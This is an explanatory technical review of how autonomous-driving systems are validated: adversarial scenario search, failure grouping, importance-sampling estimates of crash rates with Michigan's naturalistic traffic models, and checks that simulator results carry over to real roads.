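A search scored on collisions will find the easiest way to cause one, which is often unrealistic. For example, the other car might move 3.5 m sideways into the ego vehicle's lane in one second. Accelerating sideways for half the distance and slowing for the other half takes 4 × 3.5 / 1² = 14 m/s², about twice what tyres can manage on a dry road.

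The remedy is to set physical limits and discard any scenario that breaks them. Xiao and colleagues use 7 m/s² for speeding up or braking, 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, and 12.65 m/s³ for how quickly forward acceleration or braking may change. Under the sideways limit, the same lane change takes at least 2.2 seconds. That limit also excludes some real emergency swerves, so a team should keep a few faster swerves for separate tests. Physical limits also miss some behaviour that is physically possible but unlikely, such as a driver steering towards the ego vehicle every time it moves away.

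Other collisions are physically possible but not the system's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tried AST with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. The search returned 25 failures, the maximum requested. In all 25, the front car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

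One remedy is to count a collision only if the car broke a rule beforehand. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define a safe distance and how each party must respond when the distance is too small. In a simpler test with one car and one pedestrian, most collisions from the original search were not the car's fault. With RSS in the reward, the car responded improperly before every collision, and in most cases it did so for more than a quarter of the run. The search also found an important new failure in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian in front of it.

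The other remedy is to replay the attack against a reference driver, as in the pass rules described earlier. Xiao and colleagues keep the attacking car's path fixed, replace the system's braking with that of the Fuzzy Safety Model from UN Regulation 157, and blame the system only if the model avoids the collision. They tested a research planner in simulations based on nuScenes, a public set of city driving recordings, and compared CARS with two published generators (STRIVE and SafeSim) and a rule-based one (Bezier-CAT) that steers a car along an intercepting curve:

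| Generator | Collisions the reference driver avoided | Average share of each run beyond the physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS, simplified model | 45.2% | 27.40% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

If STRIVE produced 1,000 collisions, only about 73 would point to a fault in the planner by this test. Limiting the diffusion model in CARS to one kind of movement at a time, instead of a mixture of eight, is alone enough to halve the share of useful collisions. The published reward has no term for responsibility, so much of the improvement probably comes from more realistic movement.

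The 88.7% depends on the reference driver. It falls to 79.7% with a Japanese model of a careful driver and rises to 97.1% with RSS. All three models avoided the same 73.8% of the collisions. This lowest figure is the safest to use, especially since the Fuzzy Safety Model braked earlier than most real drivers in the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied. In German roundabouts, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5% of collisions. It can brake but not steer, which limits its ability to avoid a car coming from the side. The tests also covered only conflicts between vehicles, with one attacker at a time.

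### Copies of one failure

The 25 failures in which a pedestrian walked up to a stopped car were essentially the same failure. To get more variety, Corso and colleagues gave their search extra points for failures that differed from those already found. They measured the difference between two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments. The next 25 failures included four in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, so the change increased variety but did not ensure that the car was at fault.

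A team can use the same distance to group failures afterwards. Two collisions whose paths differ by 0.3 m on average probably reflect the same problem, while a difference of 6 m suggests separate problems. But similar paths can have different causes. A car may hit a pedestrian because it never detected her or because it expected her to stop, and the two recordings could look identical.

Kim and colleagues could do better because they had Apollo's internal messages. They sorted the 520 failures into 156 groups by type of failure, vehicle movements and error messages, then studied the groups by hand and traced them to 15 causes. A report should therefore make clear whether it is counting individual failures, groups or causes. The patches provided a check on the grouping, because a correct fix should remove every failure in its group. That check is weaker for an end-to-end system, because retraining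 changes all of its behaviour at once and a failure may disappear for unrelated reasons.

### Simulator faults

A search is as good at finding faults in the simulator as in the car, and one of Apollo's bugs shows how hard the two can be to separate. Apollo does not plan a lane change if the centres of the two lanes are too far apart. Its map marked the lanes as 3.5 m wide, and a 0.3 m allowance set the limit at 3.8 m. The measured distance was 3.88 m, so Apollo did not plan the lane change and the car never reached its destination. Kim and colleagues count this as a configuration error in Apollo, since it should tolerate the extra 8 cm or at least report the problem. But developers had converted the map from the simulator's own, and the failure might not have appeared on a more consistent map.

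When the search finds a failure, the tester should replay the exact scenario, perhaps 20 times, then again on a faster computer and with corrected map data. If the failure occurs only when the computer is overloaded, late sensor messages may be the cause. If possible, the tester should also try to reproduce the failure in a second simulator or compare the simulated sensor data with real recordings. A failure that still appears real after these checks is worth a developer's time.

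### What practitioners thought of 17 methods

Engineers who might use these tools share some of the doubts. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues asked staff at a long-established car company what they most needed from testing research. Two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. Staff proposed 12 questions, and the two rated highest were how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. From 1,389 papers, the researchers selected 17 that addressed these questions. Sixteen are about generating difficult scenarios, and only one is about completeness.

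They then presented the 17 studies to 21 practitioners. The paper does not rank the studies, but the comments fall roughly into these groups:

| Reaction | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fits current work or a known need | 9 | Testing the hardest cases a car can still handle; coordinating several cars to create a conflict; varying scenarios taken from real data |
| Useful or promising, but not in use | 4 | Fuzzing with arbitrary scenario changes; generating video for several cameras at once |
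| Doubtful or low priority | 4 | Altering individual pixels; finding deadlocks between several automated cars |

The first group includes work by Li and Sifakis on the hardest solvable cases, where the practitioners thought differences between systems would show most clearly. It also includes a study that used a patterned T-shirt to make a system drive dangerously near a pedestrian. The practitioners had seen similar problems, in which systems partly or entirely missed pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

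The practitioners were less interested in methods that only try to break a rule, such as a speed limit, because the resulting scenarios were hard to interpret and could be unrealistic. They also doubted that a camera would ever record the pixel changes. Some of the methods they liked better were hard to use in practice, because many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely alter, and several methods need a long chain of separate tools. The practitioners also wanted a common way to compare the methods, but nobody has provided one yet.

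The practitioners were reacting to presentations at one company and had not tried the tools. They liked the idea of training a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions, for instance, but a pedestrian trained without restrictions could easily repeat the 25 useless failures at the crosswalk.

### What a search result supports

One confirmed failure proves that the system has a weakness, at least in simulation. But as with the Michigan test, the share of runs that fail is not a crash rate. Kim and colleagues found failures in 2.5% of their tests, and a better search would have raised that figure without any change to Apollo. Suppose a system fails in one of every 100,000 everyday cut-ins, and a search finds the dangerous region and produces 2,000 failures there out of 5,000 total runs. Then 40% of the search's runs fail, even though the system fails in only 0.001% of everyday cut-ins. Estimating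 the everyday rate requires a method that corrects for how often the search tests dangerous cases.

A search that finds no failures supports even weaker conclusions. The Apollo search used one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, and no pedestrians, so it could not have shown whether Apollo hits pedestrians, however long it ran. Before relying on such a result, a team should write down which road users, movements and conditions the search could change, and which kinds of failure it could detect.

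The team can also test the search by planting faults. It might make ten copies of the system, each with a different defect, such as ignoring motorcycles for one second after a lane change. If the search finds only four of the ten defects, it probably misses many real ones too. If it also finds eight real weaknesses, the team might guess that about 20 exist in the situations the search covers, assuming the real ones are as hard to find as the planted ones.

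### When to stop

As in road testing, finding fewer new kinds of failure is a rough sign that fewer remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. With 200 failures and six kinds seen once, that is 6 / 200 = 3%. The formula assumes that failures arrive independently from an unchanging source, which is reasonable for random testing but not for an evolutionary search that keeps returning to the same area. In the Apollo tests, every cause appeared at least twice, so the formula would give zero, even though Apollo could still have had faults beyond the fifteen found.

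The curve of bugs found over time can flatten while many bugs remain. In the nine-hour comparison, random testing found four bugs within three hours and none in the remaining six, while the full method found ten over the same nine hours. A team watching only the random-testing curve might have concluded that it had found nearly everything.

When a search stops finding new kinds of failure, the team should change the search before ending it. They could use another algorithm, score the smallest gap instead of the average, or add a pedestrian. If each change soon produces new kinds of failure, the earlier search stopped finding them because of its own limits. The team has better grounds for stopping when several different searches have all stopped finding new kinds of failure, though this still can't rule out failures in situations that none of the searches could create.

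## Estimating a crash rate in simulation

Importance sampling lets a team estimate the everyday crash rate by making dangerous events far more common in the simulator than in real traffic, then giving each result a weight that reflects how rare the event is in real traffic. To calculate the weights, the team needs a naturalistic driving environment, which is simulated traffic that matches real traffic in behaviour and crash frequency.

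### Building naturalistic traffic

Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed much of this method. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues built a motorway version from recordings of ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. They kept only data from driving in dry daylight at 20 to 40 m/s, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

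Once a second, each simulated car randomly takes one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration between −4 and 2 m/s². The probability of each action is based on how often real drivers took it in the same situation. Suppose the recordings of real drivers contain 10,000 moments in which a driver was 30 m behind another car at the same speed, and the driver moved left in 20 of them. A simulated car in that position then moves left with a probability of 0.2%.

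Feng and colleagues ran this traffic for about 20,000 km and found that its speeds and gaps closely matched those in the recordings. Its crashes may still be unrealistic, because normal driving data contain very few crashes to learn from.

For city traffic, Liu and colleagues therefore add a model of human error, which they detail in a May 2025 version of their study. They start with standard models of car following and lane changing, in which drivers normally never crash. They then give each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking something, such as a nearby car or a traffic light, for a certain time. A driver who overlooks a traffic light may run it and hit someone.

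Next, Liu and colleagues adjust these probabilities until the simulated crashes match Michigan's crash records. If the simulation produces 0.8 rear-end crashes per million miles and the recorded rate is 1.2, multiplying the probability of overlooking the car ahead by 1.5 should roughly correct the difference. Because one kind of error can cause several types of crash, a program chooses all the multipliers together to minimize the total mismatch. Crashes increase only approximately in proportion to the probability of an error, so the researchers keep each multiplier between 0.5 and 2, rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment.

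Traffic in the final simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. Its mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's. However, the researchers had tuned the model to the same five years of records, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It would be better to tune the model on some of the records and test whether it predicts the rest. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

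### Why the weights give the right rate

The simplest way to use this traffic is to let the system drive in it and count the crashes. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes, or (1.645 / 0.3)². A system that crashes 3 times per million miles would have to drive about 10 million simulated miles to crash 30 times, and the team would have to repeat the test for every new version.

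Importance sampling reduces the number of miles by changing the traffic. Let P(x) be the natural probability of an episode x, meaning one complete test run, and let c(x) be the chance that the system crashes in it. The crash rate per episode is the sum over all possible episodes:

rate = Σ P(x) × c(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of the same episode in the altered traffic. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

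rate = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

The second sum is an average over episodes from the altered traffic, with each crash multiplied by the weight P(x) / q(x). The algebra requires q(x) to be above zero for every natural episode in which the system could crash, since a test can't count crashes in episodes it never produces.

Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre occurs in 1 of 100,000 natural episodes, and the tester raises its frequency to 1 in 10. The system crashes in 20% of the episodes that contain the manoeuvre and in no others.

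| | Natural traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the manoeuvre | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Episodes with a crash | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| Estimated rate | 2 per million | 0.02 × 0.0001 = 2 per million |
| Episodes for ten expected crashes | 5 million | 500 |

The team gets the same estimate from one ten-thousandth of the runs. The team still counts the runs without a crash, because it divides by the total number of runs.

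An episode usually lasts many time steps, and the tester may alter the traffic at several of them. The weight of the whole episode is the product of the weights at each step. If two separate manoeuvres each have a weight of 0.01, a crash that follows both has a weight of 0.0001.

### Choosing the car and the moment

Altering every car at every moment would give a few runs enormous weights and the rest almost none, because the weights multiply. Feng and colleagues therefore alter at most one car at a time, and only when it could cause a crash. Altering one car is usually enough, since about 91.5% of fatal injuries in the 2018 US figures they cite came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

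Every second, their program scores each manoeuvre that each nearby car could make. The score, called criticality, is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. With invented numbers:

| Possible manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the left cuts in | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
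| Car far behind changes lane | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The program adds up the scores for each car and selects the car with the highest total, here the one on the left. If every total is zero, it does not change the traffic. Multiplying by the natural probability keeps the program from choosing deadly manoeuvres that real drivers never make.

The tester can't know the chance of a crash in advance, because the system is a black box. The program therefore uses a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the system. Feng and colleagues used standard models of car following and lane changing. A team could also build a surrogate from the test results of the system's previous version.

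The selected car then draws its manoeuvre from a mixture:

q(u) = ε × P(u) + (1 − ε) × V(u) / C

Here P(u) is the natural probability of manoeuvre u, V(u) is its criticality, and C is the car's total criticality. The car behaves naturally with probability ε and otherwise favours dangerous manoeuvres. If ε is 0.5 and cutting in is the left car's only dangerous manoeuvre, it cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1, or about 50%. Cutting in then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5005, or about 0.002, and any other manoeuvre has a weight of 2.

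The natural part of the mixture protects against a bad surrogate by giving every natural manoeuvre some probability in the test and limiting the weight at each step to 1/ε.

The formula that Liu and colleagues printed in 2026 leaves out the natural part and sets ε to 3,000. It can't be correct as printed, because the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1. In their 2025 version, 3,000 is a multiplier on the natural probability of each collision that the program predicts, and the result is capped at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. At an intersection, a predicted collision with a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 would rise to 3%, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 10% instead of 30%. A team that wants to copy the method should use the 2021 formula or write out this capped version in full.

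Feng and colleagues tried their method on two driving models that they had built themselves. Each test covered 400 m of motorway, and they counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| System under test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traffic models | 43.9 million tests | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

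The program altered fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. For the second system, the researchers also compared the rates of five types of crash, and the weighted rates agreed with those from natural traffic within the precision of the test.

The number of tests needed varied a lot. When the researchers repeated the second system's test ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, well below the 23,200 in their main result. A team should therefore not stop the first time its error margin looks small enough.

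### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method uses a fixed rule to decide when a car should become dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make that decision.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because crashes are so rare that the network could train on thousands of uneventful runs and learn nothing about which manoeuvres cause them. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the moments when no crash is near and joins the critical ones that remain. Mcity, the university's test facility, describes the deleted parts as long spans in which other road users behave responsibly and as expected.

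In a trial aimed only at causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to raise the crash rate, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

A test that produces many crashes can still give a poor estimate of the crash rate, because the error depends on the squares of the crashes' weights. One crash with a weight of 1 adds as much to the variance as 100 million crashes with a weight of 0.0001. The researchers therefore penalised the network for each crash according to its weight. The network does best by making the crashes most likely in natural driving common in the test, so that each one has a small weight.

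The choice of training traffic also affected the estimate. In one version, the network trained on the traffic it was producing. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate, even though the number of crashes had risen during training, which looked like success. Collecting the training data with a fixed policy that did not change as the network learned avoided this problem.

On a two-lane motorway, the finished method needed an average of 91,000 tests to reach the 30% margin, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. At a busy roundabout in Germany, it needed 3,760 instead of 8.9 million. The researchers also tried trips of up to 25 km and a second driving model. For the second model, they reused the trained traffic unchanged and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests.

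The check against natural traffic could only be rough. On the motorway, the researchers ran 234 million natural tests at a crash rate of 0.158 per million, or about 37 crashes. That is enough to estimate the true rate to within about 27%, but the rate for any one crash type is less certain. The agreement therefore rules out a large error in the method, though the method could still be off by 20%.

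### Autoware's estimated crash rate

Liu and colleagues used weighted traffic of this kind in the Driving Intelligence Test, the second half of their assessment of Autoware.Universe. They rebuilt the Mcity track in simulation, with a 1,000-foot urban road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Autoware drove about 3,500 episodes in daytime and fair weather, and each episode ended when it completed a lap or crashed.

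Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. The human rate in the Michigan records was 3.00 per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. Flaws in the human benchmark can't explain a gap that large. Even if the records missed half of all human crashes, Autoware would still have crashed about 500 times as often.

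Autoware's crash rate is high enough that the team could check the weighted estimate by simulating unaltered traffic. Autoware should crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles, which would take 500 hours at 20 mph if the simulator runs in real time. The weighted test took about 936 hours. Importance sampling is useful mainly for a system with a crash rate close to the human rate, which would need 10 million miles to produce 30 crashes.

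The test also exposed three faults:

- **Getting stuck in a roundabout.** When another car edged slightly into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then stopped for good. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers have since fixed the fault.
- **Yielding too late.** When Autoware had the right of way, it did not respond to an aggressive driver until the other car was already in its path. This caused several crashes, especially at roundabouts.
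- **Ignoring other drivers' red lights.** While turning left on green, Autoware stopped in the intersection for a car on the cross street. Its prediction software does not use traffic lights, so it expected the car to drive through a red one. Autoware's manual already lists this limitation.

The crash rate does not fully reflect the roundabout fault. According to the 2025 version of the study, the researchers excluded episodes in which the simulator or Autoware behaved abnormally, such as when a car got stuck. Other drivers may well hit a car that stops for good in a roundabout. A test report should therefore state how many runs the team excluded and how the estimate changes if they all count as failures.

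As in the competency test, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception, so the figure covers only its planning. An end-to-end system has no separate planner to test, so testing it would require realistic simulated sensor data.

The crash rate and the newer competency results may not describe the same set-up, so combining them could be misleading. The same rate, number of episodes and computing time appear in the 2025 version, so the estimate probably comes from that earlier experiment. The competency results, however, changed between the two versions. For example, Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases in 2025 but passed all 36 in 2026.

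### What "unbiased" means

Both Michigan teams call their estimates unbiased. In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues define this as having the same expected value as estimates from the naturalistic driving environment. By this definition, an estimate can be unbiased even if that environment doesn't match real roads.

Suppose a system's true rate is 4 crashes per million miles, and half of those crashes begin with another driver running a red light. If simulated drivers run red lights only half as often as real ones, the rate in simulation is 3 per million miles. Importance sampling will estimate the simulated rate accurately, and more runs will make the team more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

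Some hazards may be missing from the simulation. The researchers left rain and darkness out of the data for the 2021 motorway traffic. All the crashes that Liu and colleagues illustrate from the Driving Intelligence Test are between vehicles, but Autoware did worst in the competency test when pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk. Anyone who uses such a crash rate should check which road users it covers.

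Drivers may also behave differently around an automated vehicle. For example, they might overtake a robotaxi that hesitates at every merge, or follow it too closely. Matching human crash records shows that the model reproduces crashes among human drivers, but not that it predicts these responses.

### When the surrogate is wrong

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of a test, but a team normally runs the test once, so its estimate can be far from that average. This matters most when the system has a weakness that the surrogate lacks.

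In the earlier example, the system crashed only after the dangerous manoeuvre, at a rate of 2 per million episodes. Suppose it also has an unknown fault that causes one crash per million in ordinary traffic, so its true rate is 3 per million. The test makes ordinary episodes slightly less common than they naturally are, which gives them a weight of 1.11. If 2,200 teams each ran the 500-episode test, only about one of them would see a crash from the unknown fault. That team's estimate would be more than 2,200 per million, while the others would report about 2 on average. The average over all the teams would match the true rate of 3, but nearly every team's estimate would leave out the unknown fault, which accounts for a third of the risk.

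A longer test makes the error harder to notice. With 5,000 episodes, a typical team would record about 100 crashes and report a rate of 2 per million, give or take 16%. The true rate of 3 per million is far outside that margin, and the team would still have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing the unknown fault.

Autoware has shown this kind of weakness. In two low-risk roundabout cases from the competency test, it passed the merging point ahead of another car, then braked almost to a stop, and the other car hit it from behind. It crashed in all six runs. A surrogate modelled on human drivers would probably have kept moving, so the program would assign a low risk to the other car's approach and would not make it more common.

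The main objection to relying on importance sampling for a learned system is that it saves miles because the tester assumes most traffic is harmless to the system, and for a black box that assumption is partly a guess. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out unknown faults that occur more than once per million episodes takes about 3 million ordinary episodes without a failure. That would use up more than half of the roughly 5 million episodes the method saved in the example.

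A team can reduce the problem by updating the surrogate with each batch of results. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to this kind of adaptive testing. Each run must keep the weight calculated for the traffic it used, even if later runs use different traffic. The surrogate can learn only from failures that testing has already found, so the team should also keep running some tests in unaltered traffic and use the search methods described earlier to look for weaknesses.

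### Signs of a bad estimate

The most common warning sign is that a few crashes have much larger weights than the rest. Suppose a test produces 50 crashes, of which 49 have a weight of 0.0001 and one has a weight of 0.01. That one crash supplies two-thirds of the estimate. A useful summary is the effective number of crashes:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 0.0149² / 0.0001005, or about 2.2. The 50 crashes give about as much information as two equally weighted crashes, so the team's estimate of the crash rate is very uncertain.

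Weighting crashes loses some information even in good tests. In the 2023 motorway experiment, about 0.32% of test runs ended in a crash, so 91,000 runs would produce about 290 crashes. In natural traffic, only 30 crashes are needed for the same precision, so each weighted crash gave roughly a tenth as much information as an ordinary one. The test still needed far fewer runs, because crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in natural traffic.

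Long trips make large weights more likely. With ε at 0.5, the weight doubles each time the selected car could do something dangerous but doesn't. After ten such chances, about one run in 1,000 has a weight of about 1,000, and a crash in that run would dominate the estimate. The 2025 version limits ε to 0.1, so each harmless outcome raises the weight by at most 11%, and ten raise it less than threefold.

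A team should run several checks before it reports a rate:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight of all runs, including those without a crash | Not close to 1 | An error in the formula, or natural traffic that the test hardly ever produces |
| Effective number of crashes | Far below the actual number | A few large weights |
| Estimate plotted against the number of runs | Long flat stretches, then sudden jumps | Rare crashes with large weights |
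| Repeats with new random seeds and another ε | Results differ by more than their error margins | Error margins that are too narrow |
| A different surrogate | New types of crash, or a different rate | A poor guess at the system's weak points |
| A batch of unaltered traffic | A type of crash that the weighted test did not produce | The same |
| A changed traffic model | The rate moves a lot | Heavy dependence on one assumption |

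The average weight should be 1 because the natural probabilities of all episodes add up to 1. In the earlier example, nine-tenths of the runs have a weight of 1.11 and one-tenth have a weight of 0.0001, so the average is about 1.

Checking the weights alone would not reveal the unknown fault in that example. The average weight would be 1, and every crash the typical team saw would have the same weight, so the effective number of crashes would equal the actual number. Only a different surrogate or a large batch of unaltered traffic has a fair chance of revealing the fault.

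The last check in the table measures how much the result depends on the traffic model. The team might double the rate at which simulated drivers run red lights and estimate the crash rate again. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.1 per million, an error in that assumption hardly matters. If it rises to 3.5, the team needs better data on red-light running before it compares the system with human drivers. The team can run this check only on hazards already in the model. To find missing hazards, it has to compare the simulated traffic with crash records and driving logs that it did not use to build the model.

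## Checking that simulator results hold on the road

Most of the methods described so far run in simulation, so their results are relevant to a release only if the system would behave the same way on a real road. Liao and colleagues drew seven unmet demands from their survey, including the gap between simulation and real-world testing. According to Song and colleagues, European type-approval rules require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use.

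### Three gaps

A simulator can be wrong about what the sensors would see, how other road users would react, and how the vehicle would move. Small errors can add up. Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s sees a pedestrian step out 20 m ahead. In the simulator it brakes at once at 6 m/s² and stops after 12 m. On the real road, glare delays detection by half a second, which adds 6 m to the stopping distance, and worn tyres limit braking to 5 m/s², which adds another 2.4 m. Either problem alone would leave room to stop, but with both the car needs 20.4 m and hits the pedestrian. If the simulated pedestrian always jumps back when a car approaches, the tester won't discover the collision even after correcting the other two errors.

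With a modular system, a tester can avoid the sensor gap by giving the planner a list of objects, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware. An end-to-end system needs camera images or lidar data instead, so all three gaps affect what the network receives:

- **Sensors.** Textures, reflections and noise go straight into the network, and nobody knows which of them influence its driving.
- **Other road users.** On an object list, a pedestrian is a box moving at 1.4 m/s. In a camera image she also has legs that swing and a head that turns, and the network may rely on those cues.
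- **Vehicle movement.** If the simulated car turns more sharply than the real one, its camera ends up somewhere else, the network receives a different view, and it steers differently again.

Many end-to-end systems output a path, which a separate controller turns into steering and braking. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that paths that change from one moment to the next can destabilise the vehicle. For example, a path that jumps 0.2 m left and then 0.2 m right at every update is never far from the correct one, but a car that follows it may weave. A tester has to simulate the controller and the vehicle to find out whether it does.

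### Where log replay breaks down

The simplest way to get realistic input is log replay, in which the tester plays back a recorded drive with the system in place of the original driver. This works well as long as the system keeps the car close to the recorded path and speed.

Suppose the original driver was travelling at 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind. In the replay, the system slows to 10 m/s, but the recorded car keeps its speed and hits it from behind about three seconds later. The test records a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. Replay can also hide bad driving. If a recorded car slowed down to let the original driver merge, it will slow down again even if the system merges far too aggressively.

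If the planner uses object lists, the tester can recalculate each object's position relative to the ego vehicle after the vehicle leaves the recorded path. Recorded images are harder to correct. If the system is 1.5 m to the left of the original car, the recording has no picture from that position and may not show a cyclist who would now be visible behind a parked van.

### Three repairs

A reactive traffic model replaces the recorded movements with simulated drivers who respond to the ego vehicle. These drivers may respond too well, braking perfectly whenever the system cuts in too closely. Testers can reduce this risk by calibrating the traffic to crash records, as described earlier, and by repeating a scenario with drivers who react a second late.

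Scene reconstruction software uses camera and lidar recordings to build a 3D model of the street, then renders the view from wherever the ego vehicle goes. NVIDIA's AlpaSim is an open-source simulator of this kind, designed for end-to-end models. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim renders what virtual cameras would see from the vehicle's current position, passes the images to the driving system and moves the vehicle before rendering again. It uses a separate geometric model to check for collisions and driving off the road, so these checks don't depend on image quality.

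Reconstructed images get worse as the vehicle moves away from the recorded path. The technical report *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists blur, missing content, ghosting and floating shapes among the faults. Testers are most interested in what happens after the system goes off course, which is when the images are least reliable.

The third repair is a world model, a network that uses earlier camera images, a simplified map of the scene and the vehicle's latest action to generate the next images. NVIDIA trained one, OmniDreams, on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. It can add snow to a sunny street or a mattress to the roof of a car, which a reconstruction of the original recording can't easily do. But no camera recorded these additions, so the result can look convincing and still be wrong.

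Invented objects can also cause errors in the scoring. OmniDreams normally receives a map with a box for every moving road user. NVIDIA found that adding an unusual object only to the first image caused visual faults because the map had no matching box, so it trained a version that can work without some of the boxes. But if a deer exists only in the images, a collision checker that uses geometry presumably won't detect the car hitting it. The tester has to add the deer to the geometry too.

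### How far to trust the generated images

NVIDIA tested OmniDreams on 1,000 video clips kept out of training. It ran standard detection software on the generated images to see whether vehicles and lane lines appeared where the map had placed them. On scales from 0 to 1, the final model scored 0.40 for vehicles and 0.83 for lane lines. NVIDIA's table has no scores for the same software on the original videos, so a reader can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the detector rather than the generated images.

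The images also become less realistic during a run. NVIDIA measured this with Fréchet video distance, a statistical measure of how much the simulated video differs from real video. In 20-second runs, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. NVIDIA says quality remains decent even after minutes, but it would still be better to start each run shortly before the critical event.

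The simulator can also delay a system's reactions. OmniDreams generates 8 frames at a time for one camera or 16 for four. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames last 0.53 seconds, and AlpaSim keeps the ego vehicle and the traffic on their planned paths until the next batch starts. A car at 15 m/s therefore covers 8 m before it can respond to anything new. On the road, a system that updates its plan ten times a second would cover 1.5 m between updates, so if it brakes late in this simulator, the simulator may be the cause.

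Results from AlpaSim need a similar check on how the simulated traffic behaves. In a test on 574 reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9%, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of that. The OmniDreams report describes other road users' movements as set in advance, for example from recordings. If that was true of this test, some of the rear collisions may have involved cars that could not brake.

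These checks measure the images and the simulated driving. To validate the simulator for a particular system, a team also needs to compare how that system behaves in simulation with how it behaves in a real vehicle.

### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Developers often score a system on recordings of human driving before trying it in a closed-loop simulator, because these open-loop tests are fast and repeatable. The usual score is displacement error, the average distance between the system's planned path and the path the human drove.

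*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of each route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A system that finishes 80% of a route and hits one vehicle gets 80 × 0.6 = 48 points.

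They also looked at a newer open-loop score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a four-second planned path against recorded traffic:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation for a useful displacement error should be close to −1, because a smaller error is better.

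| Open-loop measure | Systems compared | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM: no at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 |
| NAVSIM: progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM: full score | 8 | 0.90 |

The first figure appears to be wrong. Recalculating it from the seven pairs of scores in the paper gives −0.14, which makes displacement error look even less useful. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a simple network matched the best displacement errors on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

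The NAVSIM result is much better, but it covers only eight systems, and a correlation of 0.90 from so few is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive ranked third of the eight in NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately. CARLA is itself a simulator, so a high correlation doesn't show that NAVSIM predicts driving on a road.

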